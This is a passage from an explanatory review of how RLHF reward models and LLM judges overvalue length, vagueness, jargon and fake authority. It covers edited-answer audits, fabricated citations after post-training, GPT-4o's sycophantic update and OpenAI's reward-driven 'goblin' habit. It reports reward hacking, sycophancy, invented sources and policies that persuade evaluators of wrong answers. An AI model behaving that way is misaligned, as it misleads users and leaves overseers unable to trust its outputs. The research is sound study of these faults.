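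A later re-examination of the training code casts doubt on the source of this behaviour. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could not judge correctness. The policy received only the opening of the story, which was too little to settle the question in roughly 87% of cases. The later researchers gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and had the policy reason before answering. PPO against a general reward model then raised accuracy from about 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain with the task-specific reward model or retrain on the programming task. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where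 training had truncated about a third of the task descriptions and limited program length, which may itself have encouraged dense code. The original researchers replied that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The measurements of people are still valid. Evaluators who could consult the passage approved more than 40% of the wrong answers before PPO and at least 65% afterwards, whatever caused the change. But the reading task does not support the claim that a standard RLHF procedure produces such a policy, because a competent developer would try to give the reward model the passage. The programming result still holds, but its size is uncertain.

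The flaw illustrates a blind spot, because a reward model without the story can score only how an argument sounds. In the toy model, this amounts to deleting c, the feature for substance, from the input, so training can't give c a weight however many correct labels there are. A reward model has a similar problem whenever an answer cites a document that isn't in the prompt and whose contents the model hasn't learned.

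### How stable the labels are

As the toy model showed, random labelling mistakes do limited damage. Mistakes in the same direction matter more, and labellers make them when they rate harm. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of these pairs. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

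In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The more inconsistent half had rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency did not cancel out. The consistent annotators may not be right about harm, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. These results concern harm, not filler or fake expertise, and they don't show that inconsistent annotators are easier to impress with jargon. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

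Labellers' explanations are even less reliable. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and explain each choice on the next page. In a fifth of trials, that page showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a hedged explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which mentioned Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, for "specific and accurate information". The experiment is a reason to distrust written justifications, including those that Nvidia collected and those in the comparison of experts with crowdworkers. It doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

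The choices were not very reproducible. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024) cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic of about 60% to 70% agreement between crowdworkers. For that paper, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. The models' average score favoured the rejected answer in about a quarter of the pairs, even though they had been trained on those labels. In one such pair, a labeller had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test.

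That label does look like a mistake, but a reward model that favours long, confident answers would also disagree with a labeller who had rightly rejected one, and the scores would look the same. The researchers used GPT-4 to check the labels, and in the most disputed group it agreed with the original labels only 16% of the time. GPT-4 is a questionable judge of filler, though, because it favoured longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did in Wu and Aji's comparison. One remedy tested on HH-RLHF was to flip the disputed labels, which could also reverse the labels that teach a reward model to penalise padding.

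## Tests of reward models with edited answers

Researchers can find out what a reward model has learned by editing an answer and comparing its scores before and after. If the edit only adds jargon and the score rises, the model is rewarding jargon. Most of the difficulty is in making sure the edit doesn't also change something else about the answer.

### Why testers rewrite an answer twice

Testers can measure how jargon affects a reward model's score by editing an answer to add or remove jargon and comparing the scores of the two versions. Simply comparing the average scores of answers with and without jargon would mix several effects, because answers with jargon may also be longer or come from better-informed writers. Editing can also mix effects, because testers usually have a language model do it, and language models tend to tidy up other parts of the answer.

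*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how unintended edits can distort a test of a reward model. Its example tests whether a film review's score depends on starting with a vowel, which should not matter. The researchers added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This third version also had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel makes no difference.

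For jargon and the road-salt question, the steps would be:

1. A language model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add jargon.
3. It rewrites that version to take the jargon out again.
4. The reward model scores the two rewrites, and the tester ignores the original.
5. People compare the same two rewrites.

The estimated effect of jargon is the average, over many questions, of

r(x, jargon added) − r(x, jargon taken out again)

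Reber and colleagues prove that this average is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. A rewriter that always corrects typos meets the first condition, but one that drops a fact whenever it simplifies an answer does not, because the effect of the missing fact is then mistaken for an effect of jargon.

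With the second rewrite, the measured effect of length on scores from several leading reward models was much smaller than in a comparison of averages. The paper suggests that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. One reward model designed to remove length bias had improved less than it first appeared, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

### An audit of five features

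Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure to audit four reward models and reported two numbers for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of human judges. Neither number determines the other. Suppose a reward model prefers the version with more jargon in five of ten pairs, a skew of 50%, and most judges prefer it in two. If the model also prefers the jargon in those two pairs, it disagrees with the judges on three pairs and miscalibration is 30%. If it prefers the jargon in neither of them, it disagrees on seven pairs and miscalibration is 70%.

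GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites. The researchers tested length, structure (list formatting) and jargon on the same 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-technology research, 78 of them written by people. Three people judged each pair. The table gives averages over the four reward models.

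| Feature | Reward models prefer the version with more of it | People prefer it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |

Average miscalibration was 39.4%. The upper bound for length follows from that average and the other rows. Length and vagueness are the two features closest to filler, and the reward models preferred the longer or vaguer answer in about 60% of pairs, while people mostly chose the other version.

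In the jargon row, the reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, so they were close to indifferent where people usually objected. Two judges choosing jargon at these rates, but independently of each other, would disagree on 48.5% of pairs, so the reward models' scores did not help predict which jargon-heavy answers people would accept. A rule that always picked the plainer version would have disagreed with people on only 21% of pairs.

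With about 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The four reward models also share a training dataset, Skywork's public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, so their results are closer to a single test of that dataset than to four independent tests of reward models.

Three language models prompted to act as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They differed considerably from the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the more flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

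### What the edits change, and who judges them

An edit meant to change only style can also change substance. In the paper's example for length, the original sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version is harder to read, but it also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol, so a reward model that prefers it may be rewarding the added information. For vagueness, the change of substance is deliberate. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o was told to go deeper into the most relevant aspect, so those pairs test whether a reward model values one detailed point over many shallow ones, which is a fair test for vague filler but not a test of style alone.

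The jargon pairs test how reward models score needless jargon, but they provide little evidence about whether the models detect fake expertise. GPT-4o had to add terminology suited to "a technically proficient audience" without making the answer wrong, so its edits resemble the sentence about hemodynamic homeostasis more than the invented halide cascade in the falsely expert road-salt answer.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, explain why it is hard to change an answer's length without changing its content. The two vary together in ordinary writing, so an editor who lengthens an answer naturally will usually add something to it. Holding the content fixed means producing text that people would seldom write, such as the same point with filler and repeated sentences. Their method uses a classifier to check that each edited answer kept its meaning.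 It also makes several versions of different lengths and attributes the reward model's preference to length only if more than half of them reverse it.

A reward model might score a wrong chemistry answer written in scholarly language highly because it favours that language or because it doesn't know the chemistry. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, separate these causes by counting only pairs that a model judged correctly before the edit. They took pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and added features to the rejected answers, such as invented references, extra length or an assertive tone. A stronger model then removed any pair in which the edit had made the rejected answer the better one. If the verdict changes on a remaining pair, the added feature is the likely cause.

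Tests of this kind can only find features that someone thought to list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the scores instead. A language model reads two answers and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers then add each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both scores moved as predicted for only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations, and for 38% to 48% of those from a dedicated explainer trained on the results of such edits. Flawed rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but a plausible explanation of a reward model's scores still needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

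Miscalibration is also measured against the human majority, which in this audit was often only two to one. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The judges reached 71.9% on length, 74.1% on sycophancy, 77.3% on jargon, 80.7% on structure and 85.7% on vagueness. For length, part of the measured disagreement between reward models and people is therefore disagreement among people. The high figure for vagueness comes from three of the researchers, who labelled those pairs because the questions needed specialist knowledge and who presumably knew what the study was testing.

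A thin majority may also be wrong. Crowdworkers judged the other four features for a dollar per three or four minutes' work, and the studies of labellers showed that such readers miss many errors, especially when the tone is assertive. This matters less for the jargon pairs than it would for false claims, because when two versions state the same facts, the reader is mostly the right judge of which is easier to follow. But these readers were not the technical audience the jargon was written for, and a reward model that agreed with specialists instead would have counted as miscalibrated.

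### Whether small imbalances grow

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had jargon, labellers had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list, 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper concludes that reward models may turn subtle imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

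Some apparent amplification would occur even if training worked perfectly. A choice rate of 54.4% corresponds to log-odds of 0.18. A reward model that had learned exactly this weight for jargon would score the jargon version 0.18 higher in every otherwise identical pair. Its skew would be 100%, because skew depends only on which version scores higher, not on the size of the gap. The size of the gap matters more for the trained policy. Under the exact solution of the training objective, with β at 0.1, a gap of 0.18 would multiply the odds of the jargon version by about six.

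The individual features don't fit the amplification explanation very well either. Jargon had a figure of 54.4% in the training data and a skew of 47.5%, so it was not amplified. Structure rose from 65.5% to 89.5%, but people chose the structured version about as often once the edits had isolated it. For length and vagueness, which the reward models clearly overvalued, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as on the edited pairs, where people marked both features down. The labels therefore seem to have contained no preference for long or vague answers that training could have amplified. The preference may have come from the underlying language model or from other qualities that accompany length in the training pairs, but we can't tell which from the counts.

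The 54.4% figure is also weak evidence of bias. If a fifth of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, the margin of error would be more than four points either way. Some of the preference for jargon may have been justified, because good expert answers use technical terms. The two correlations do show that reward models and people disagree on the edited pairs. To show that a small imbalance causes this, someone would have to vary the imbalance and retrain the reward models. The researchers tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the reward models on pairs where the answer with the fault always loses, but this shows only that new data can change the scores.

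### Corrections inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues asked whether such biases persist in stronger reward models, and whether a developer could remove them without retraining. Four of their five models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, and the fifth was older. They found four other biases besides the opposite length biases in the school mathematics test.

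| Bias | What the test found | Effect of a linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Opposite in older and newer models | Smaller in both directions |
| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller in all five models |
| Position in a list of options | Deviations of 2% to 28% between positions | Significantly smaller in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models sided with a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | Less wrong agreement only at the cost of right agreement or other losses |
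| Style of particular language models | Correlation with the score of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 in places | Classed as resistant |

The agreement test counted only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

The correction works on the list of numbers, h, from which a reward model's last layer computes the score. To find the direction for hedging, the researchers fed in many answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", averaged h for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. For any new answer, they replaced h with

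h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the answer lies along that direction and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the last layer has weights w, the score changes by −α (p · h)(w · p), which is the part of it that came from the hedging direction. In the toy model this would amount to setting w_e to zero by hand.

The correction works when the reward model represents the unwanted feature separately from the useful ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after each one. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

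The results for uncertainty are the most relevant to fake expertise. Before the correction, all five reward models scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Afterwards, they still scored direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they ranked incorrectly. In a related test, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and checked whether the rating that a reward model scored highest matched that model's accuracy. A full-strength correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The correction evidently removed real information from the second model's response to confidence.

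The five biases did not include jargon or vagueness, so whether the same treatment would work on them is an open question. The division between removable and resistant biases may not be fixed, either. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last layer, choosing which attributes to correct for each new dataset, and reports less needless verbosity and sycophancy in the policies trained afterwards.

A correction that passes a test on edited answers can still fail during training, because the policy will write answers unlike the ones in the test. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO against one of the strong reward models, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also began to express too much confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred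 without the penalty. The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Picking the best of many fresh answers, as in the mathematics test above, comes closer to what a policy does in training.

### Endorsements, citations and judges as labellers

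Adding an expert's name or a scholarly reference is an easy way to make an answer look authoritative. Two large 2026 studies tested how language models respond to such signals when answering questions. Neither tested reward models, but developers use the same kinds of language model to label preference pairs.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions, attributing an answer such as B to a person of a certain rank. They tested four ranks per field on eleven models. The clearest case is a small DeepSeek-R1 model, which answered 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion attributed to a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while the same suggestion attributed to a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6 points and made the model more confident. A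 correct suggestion attributed to the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points.

The researchers read each choice from the model's output probabilities without letting it reason in writing first, which seems to have made some of the baselines unreliable. Another model scored 25.7% on the same medical questions, about what guessing would give, and a wrong suggestion from the first-year student raised its accuracy by 22 points. The study is good evidence that a stated rank can sway the answer a model gives without reasoning, but weaker evidence about models that reason before answering.

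Citations had a more complicated effect. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built 220,564 prompts that combine true or false claims with real or fabricated citations, and ran seven models on all or some of them. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, three models made fewer errors with a fabricated citation than without one, three made more, and one hardly changed. Simple deference to citations would instead have reduced errors on true claims and increased them on false ones. The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference.

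Some of the errors on true claims may be reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, as when a medical journal is cited for a fact about geography. The result means that a citation can make a judge more or less likely to accept a claim, depending on which model is the judge.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o's verdicts as a judge shifted towards whichever answer was labelled as an expert's. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested fake expertise in the text of the answers. They took 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and had a language model add invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the incorrect ones. The table shows how often three judges still picked the correct answer, first with ordinary instructions, then with a warning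 about false authority, and then after reviewing their own verdict for this bias.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warning | Review of own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The paper gives no accuracy for the unedited pairs, so the judges might have made some of these errors even without the edits. That is unlikely to explain most of them, because the same three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% on another 500 pairs from the same benchmark, where the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. A confident tone misled these judges far less often than a fake reference did.

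These are the toy model's split pairs, labelled by a judge. If a judge like Gemma got 80% of the bundled pairs right and 51% of the split ones, expert tone would have a weight of 0.67, almost the same as with no split pairs. With a stronger judge that got 95% and 78.8% right, tone would have a weight of 0.82 and substance 2.13. The correct answer would score higher, but fake expertise would still raise an answer's score considerably.

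Reviewing the verdict worked less well than a warning because the judge typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question. Yin and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for any systematic bias without naming one, and its accuracy rose only to 80.8%. A developer labelling ordinary pairs would therefore do better to name the fault. However, a warning might also lead a judge to reject real citations, which the benchmark did not test. Every invented citation in it belonged to a wrong answer, so a judge that rejected all answers with citations would have scored 100%. If such a judge were used to label training data, the reward model would learn to penalise real sources along with fake ones.

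## Evidence from released models and live services

Researchers built the material for the edited-answer tests to expose faults, so those tests can't show how often ordinary training produces padded or falsely expert answers, or whether people reward such answers in everyday use. Votes on public comparison sites and the behaviour of released models are better evidence on both questions, although in most cases nobody controlled for what else changed at the same time.

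### What people vote for

On Search Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models with web access and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to more than 12,000 of these votes, adding weights for features of the answers, like the toy model's weight on tone. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often.

To find out whether the citations had to be relevant, the researchers had a language model check each cited claim in about 800 conversations against the web page behind it. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. With either weight, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale would get about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect on users' votes.

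Irrelevant citations are a clear case of fake expertise, and here they were associated with almost as many votes as sound ones. The analysis is only correlational, and answers with many citations usually make many claims, so users who like thorough answers could produce both associations without ever looking at a link. Users did not simply defer to well-known sources, either. Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer votes, perhaps because its articles were too broad or out of date for the question.

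In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. On hard prompts, a baseline that judged answers only by length agreed with users 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the thirteen dedicated reward models did. On five benchmarks with checkable answers, the same baseline averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, offers a ranking that tries to remove this effect. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which the site's founding research group first published as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It gives length a weight γ of its own:

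log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ · (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes a 20-token gap count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

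Li and colleagues admit that the adjustment cannot separate filler from useful length. A worked explanation may make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the improvement to style, over-correcting the ranking as in the toy model. The right adjustment also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to unadjusted scores in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

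In July 2026, Arena added a ranking based on direct checks of claims. It used search agents to estimate the truth of more than two million claims from real conversations. In ordinary text conversations, answers averaged five claims, and 87% of claims were judged true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Most of the models that users liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Some of that drop is expected, because models at the top of one ranking tend to do less well on any measure that is only weakly correlated with it. The weak correlation is more useful to know about, because it means that a developer who trains on votes gets little information about accuracy. Later that month, Arena began ranking models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, and those reward models may well have learned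 the users' preference for longer answers too.

### Invented citations before and after post-training

If labellers also reward citations without opening them, training on their preferences could teach a model to invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether released models behave as this explanation predicts. Reward hacking here means scoring well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

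The 900 questions cover US federal case law, science and medicine. A third concern well-known sources, a third concern real but obscure ones, and the rest have no correct source. Twelve open-weight checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered every question. They belong to three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family includes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and versions saved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, after DPO on preference pairs, and at final release. The training stages after the base model are called post-training. Naboulsi later repeated the analysis with three more checkpoints.

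An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one invented citation, so answers without citations counted as clean. The table gives estimated fabrication rates.

| Comparison | 12 checkpoints | 15 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure sources: base model, then final release | 4.8%, 56.7% | 8.1%, 44.8% |
| Base models: neutral prompt, then a request for citations | 9.0%, 0.8% | 11.9%, 10.1% |
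| Post-trained models: neutral prompt, then a request for citations | 34.2%, 73.7% | 35.2%, 74.9% |

The rise from 4.8% to 56.7% applies only to the questions about obscure sources, and it doesn't mean that base models are more honest. They have fewer chances to invent a source because they rarely cite anything. Only 5% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final model's.

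Most of the rise in fabrication also came before any training on preferences. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, which imitates examples and uses no reward, and 17 times as high after DPO, though the margins of error are wide and overlap. The final stage did not raise the odds further, and for the two Tülu families it used verifiable rewards, not a reward model fitted to preferences.

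### Asking for sources

Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with fabricated citations from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. The share fell in the three original base models, mostly because they stopped citing. It rose from 47.8% to 71.7% in a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the fall does not hold for all base models.

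Naboulsi used a length-matched control to test whether asking for sources increases fabrication simply because longer answers have more room for citations. The control prompt asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of those answers. Asking for a longer answer therefore accounts for roughly 11 points of the increase, and asking for sources adds another 28.

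Much of the effect comes from models citing more often, and the scoring exaggerates it because one invented citation makes the whole answer count as fabricated. If each citation had an independent 30% chance of being invented, an answer with one citation would count as fabricated 30% of the time and an answer with three 66% of the time. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, adjusting for the number of citations cut the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models' responses to the request from 6.75 to 2.28.

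The percentages are also less certain than they look. A language model with web search judged the citations that academic and legal databases could not confirm. In a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, the model caught 78% of the invented citations, and about a fifth of those it flagged as invented were real. The original procedure accepted every database match, but only 12 of 20 such matches were correct, so Naboulsi had the model re-examine thousands of them. The figures here use that correction. The request for sources adds 28 points over the request for length with the correction and 13 without it, and both effects are well above zero.

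Naboulsi then built a simple preference model to test whether a reward that doesn't check if sources exist would favour the post-trained models. It used four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. After training on Tülu answers, it compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers and preferred the final model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate fell to 52%.

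Naboulsi concludes that this preference model rewards quantity rather than a scholarly appearance. Quantity clearly matters, but the test can't rule out that appearance matters too. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, presumably because neither answer cited anything, and the post-trained answer won 38 of the other 48. The preference model also seems to have learned from the contrast between base and post-trained answers rather than from people's choices, so part of its 86% would be built in. The votes on Search Arena are better evidence that people favour answers with more citations.

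### The prediction that failed

A model might invent sources because it doesn't know the real ones, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Naboulsi tried to separate the effects of ignorance and reward by comparing types of question. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure source and cannot recall one that doesn't exist, so ignorance alone should produce similar behaviour in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that if post-training rewarded convincing citations, fabrication would rise most steeply for the obscure sources.

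With twelve checkpoints, the extra rise in fabrication for obscure sources over well-known ones was too small to distinguish from zero, but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83%, and the estimate became slightly negative. This counts against the prediction that fabrication would rise more for obscure sources, more than against reward hacking in general, since a reward for citing could just as well encourage fabrication for all sources.

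Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The same results could come from ordinary instruction-following, since a model trained to follow instructions may make up sources when asked for ones it doesn't know, even if it was never rewarded for doing so. The length-matched control can't exclude this explanation because it rules out only length.

### Two habits that OpenAI traced to its rewards

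Developers can examine their own training in ways that outsiders can't. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

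OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That can happen through a change in weighting alone. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. If the ratings are added to the main signal with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer still leads by 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Ratings of this kind also have no rejected answer, because the user judges one reply without seeing the franker alternative.

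OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The company went with the numbers and later called that the wrong decision. It said afterwards that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
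- treat faults such as hallucination, deception and poor personality as grounds for stopping a launch;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, even when the numbers look good;
- sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings signal. The case is good evidence that a blind spot can go undetected in both offline tests and user trials, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were the main cause. It also concerns flattery, not filler or fake expertise.

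A case from the following year has a better-documented cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures heavily in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which partly explained the habit.

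OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet use of the words grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own answers helped to spread the habit, and a search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these words.

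This makes the timing in the citation study harder to interpret. A habit that appears after supervised fine-tuning may still have come from a reward, if an earlier model trained with that reward wrote the example answers. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to trace because a program can count the word. No single word identifies filler or fake expertise, so a developer would first need a reliable way to recognise them.

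### Changing only the reward

Released models can show that a fault reaches users, but rarely why, because several things change between versions. An answer may have become longer because users voted for length, because the example answers were long, or because a checklist rewarded covering more points. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes. Even OpenAI's comparison of goblin scores didn't include a training run with only that reward removed.

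Frick and colleagues isolated the reward model's contribution in an experiment. They had one small Llama model write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked preferred answers from this collection, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each set of picks. Chatbot Arena users then compared the copies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

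Five copies were rated higher than the original model, and four were rated slightly lower. The gap between the best and worst copies corresponds to the best winning about 56% of direct comparisons. Since the copies differed only in the reward model used to train them, the differences in rating must come from that choice or from chance. A reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the trained copy's rating better than its average result did, which fits the idea that training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. But the nine reward models differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show which feature of their data mattered. The final ratings also came from votes, which may favour longer answers.

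The same design, with a different measure, would be a decisive test of what causes fake citations. Naboulsi calls for an experiment that changes the reward during training. A developer could train three copies of one fine-tuned model, using the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. The first copy's reward would count citations without checking them, the second's would count only citations that exist and support the claim, and the third's would ignore citations. If fabrication rose much more in the first copy than in the others, the unchecked reward would be the cause. If all three invented sources equally often when asked for them, obedience to the request or habits from earlier training would be the better explanation.

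## Training experiments that add rejected answers with a known fault

A developer who suspects that a reward model overvalues jargon can add jargon to weaker answers, include them in the training data as rejected answers, and retrain the model. In the toy model, this means adding split pairs, in which the answer with substance is preferred to the answer with the expert tone. Because the developer chose the fault, retraining gives good evidence of whether the new pairs caused a change in the model's scores. But the fix is less useful if the retrained model detects only the fault in the new pairs or also gives good technical answers lower scores.

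### Rewriting the answer that had already lost

Bharadwaj and colleagues added rejected answers with a known fault to the training of the four reward models from their audit. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the fault, kept the chosen answer, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the fault. The rejected answer had already been rejected before GPT-4o made it vaguer or more technical, so the new label should be at least as reliable as the old one. They fine-tuned the models separately for each fault, on 500 to 1,000 pairs. For jargon and structure, a quarter of these were ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, which gave the feature some chance of appearing in a chosen answer too.

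Average miscalibration across the five faults fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Fault | Pairs used | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
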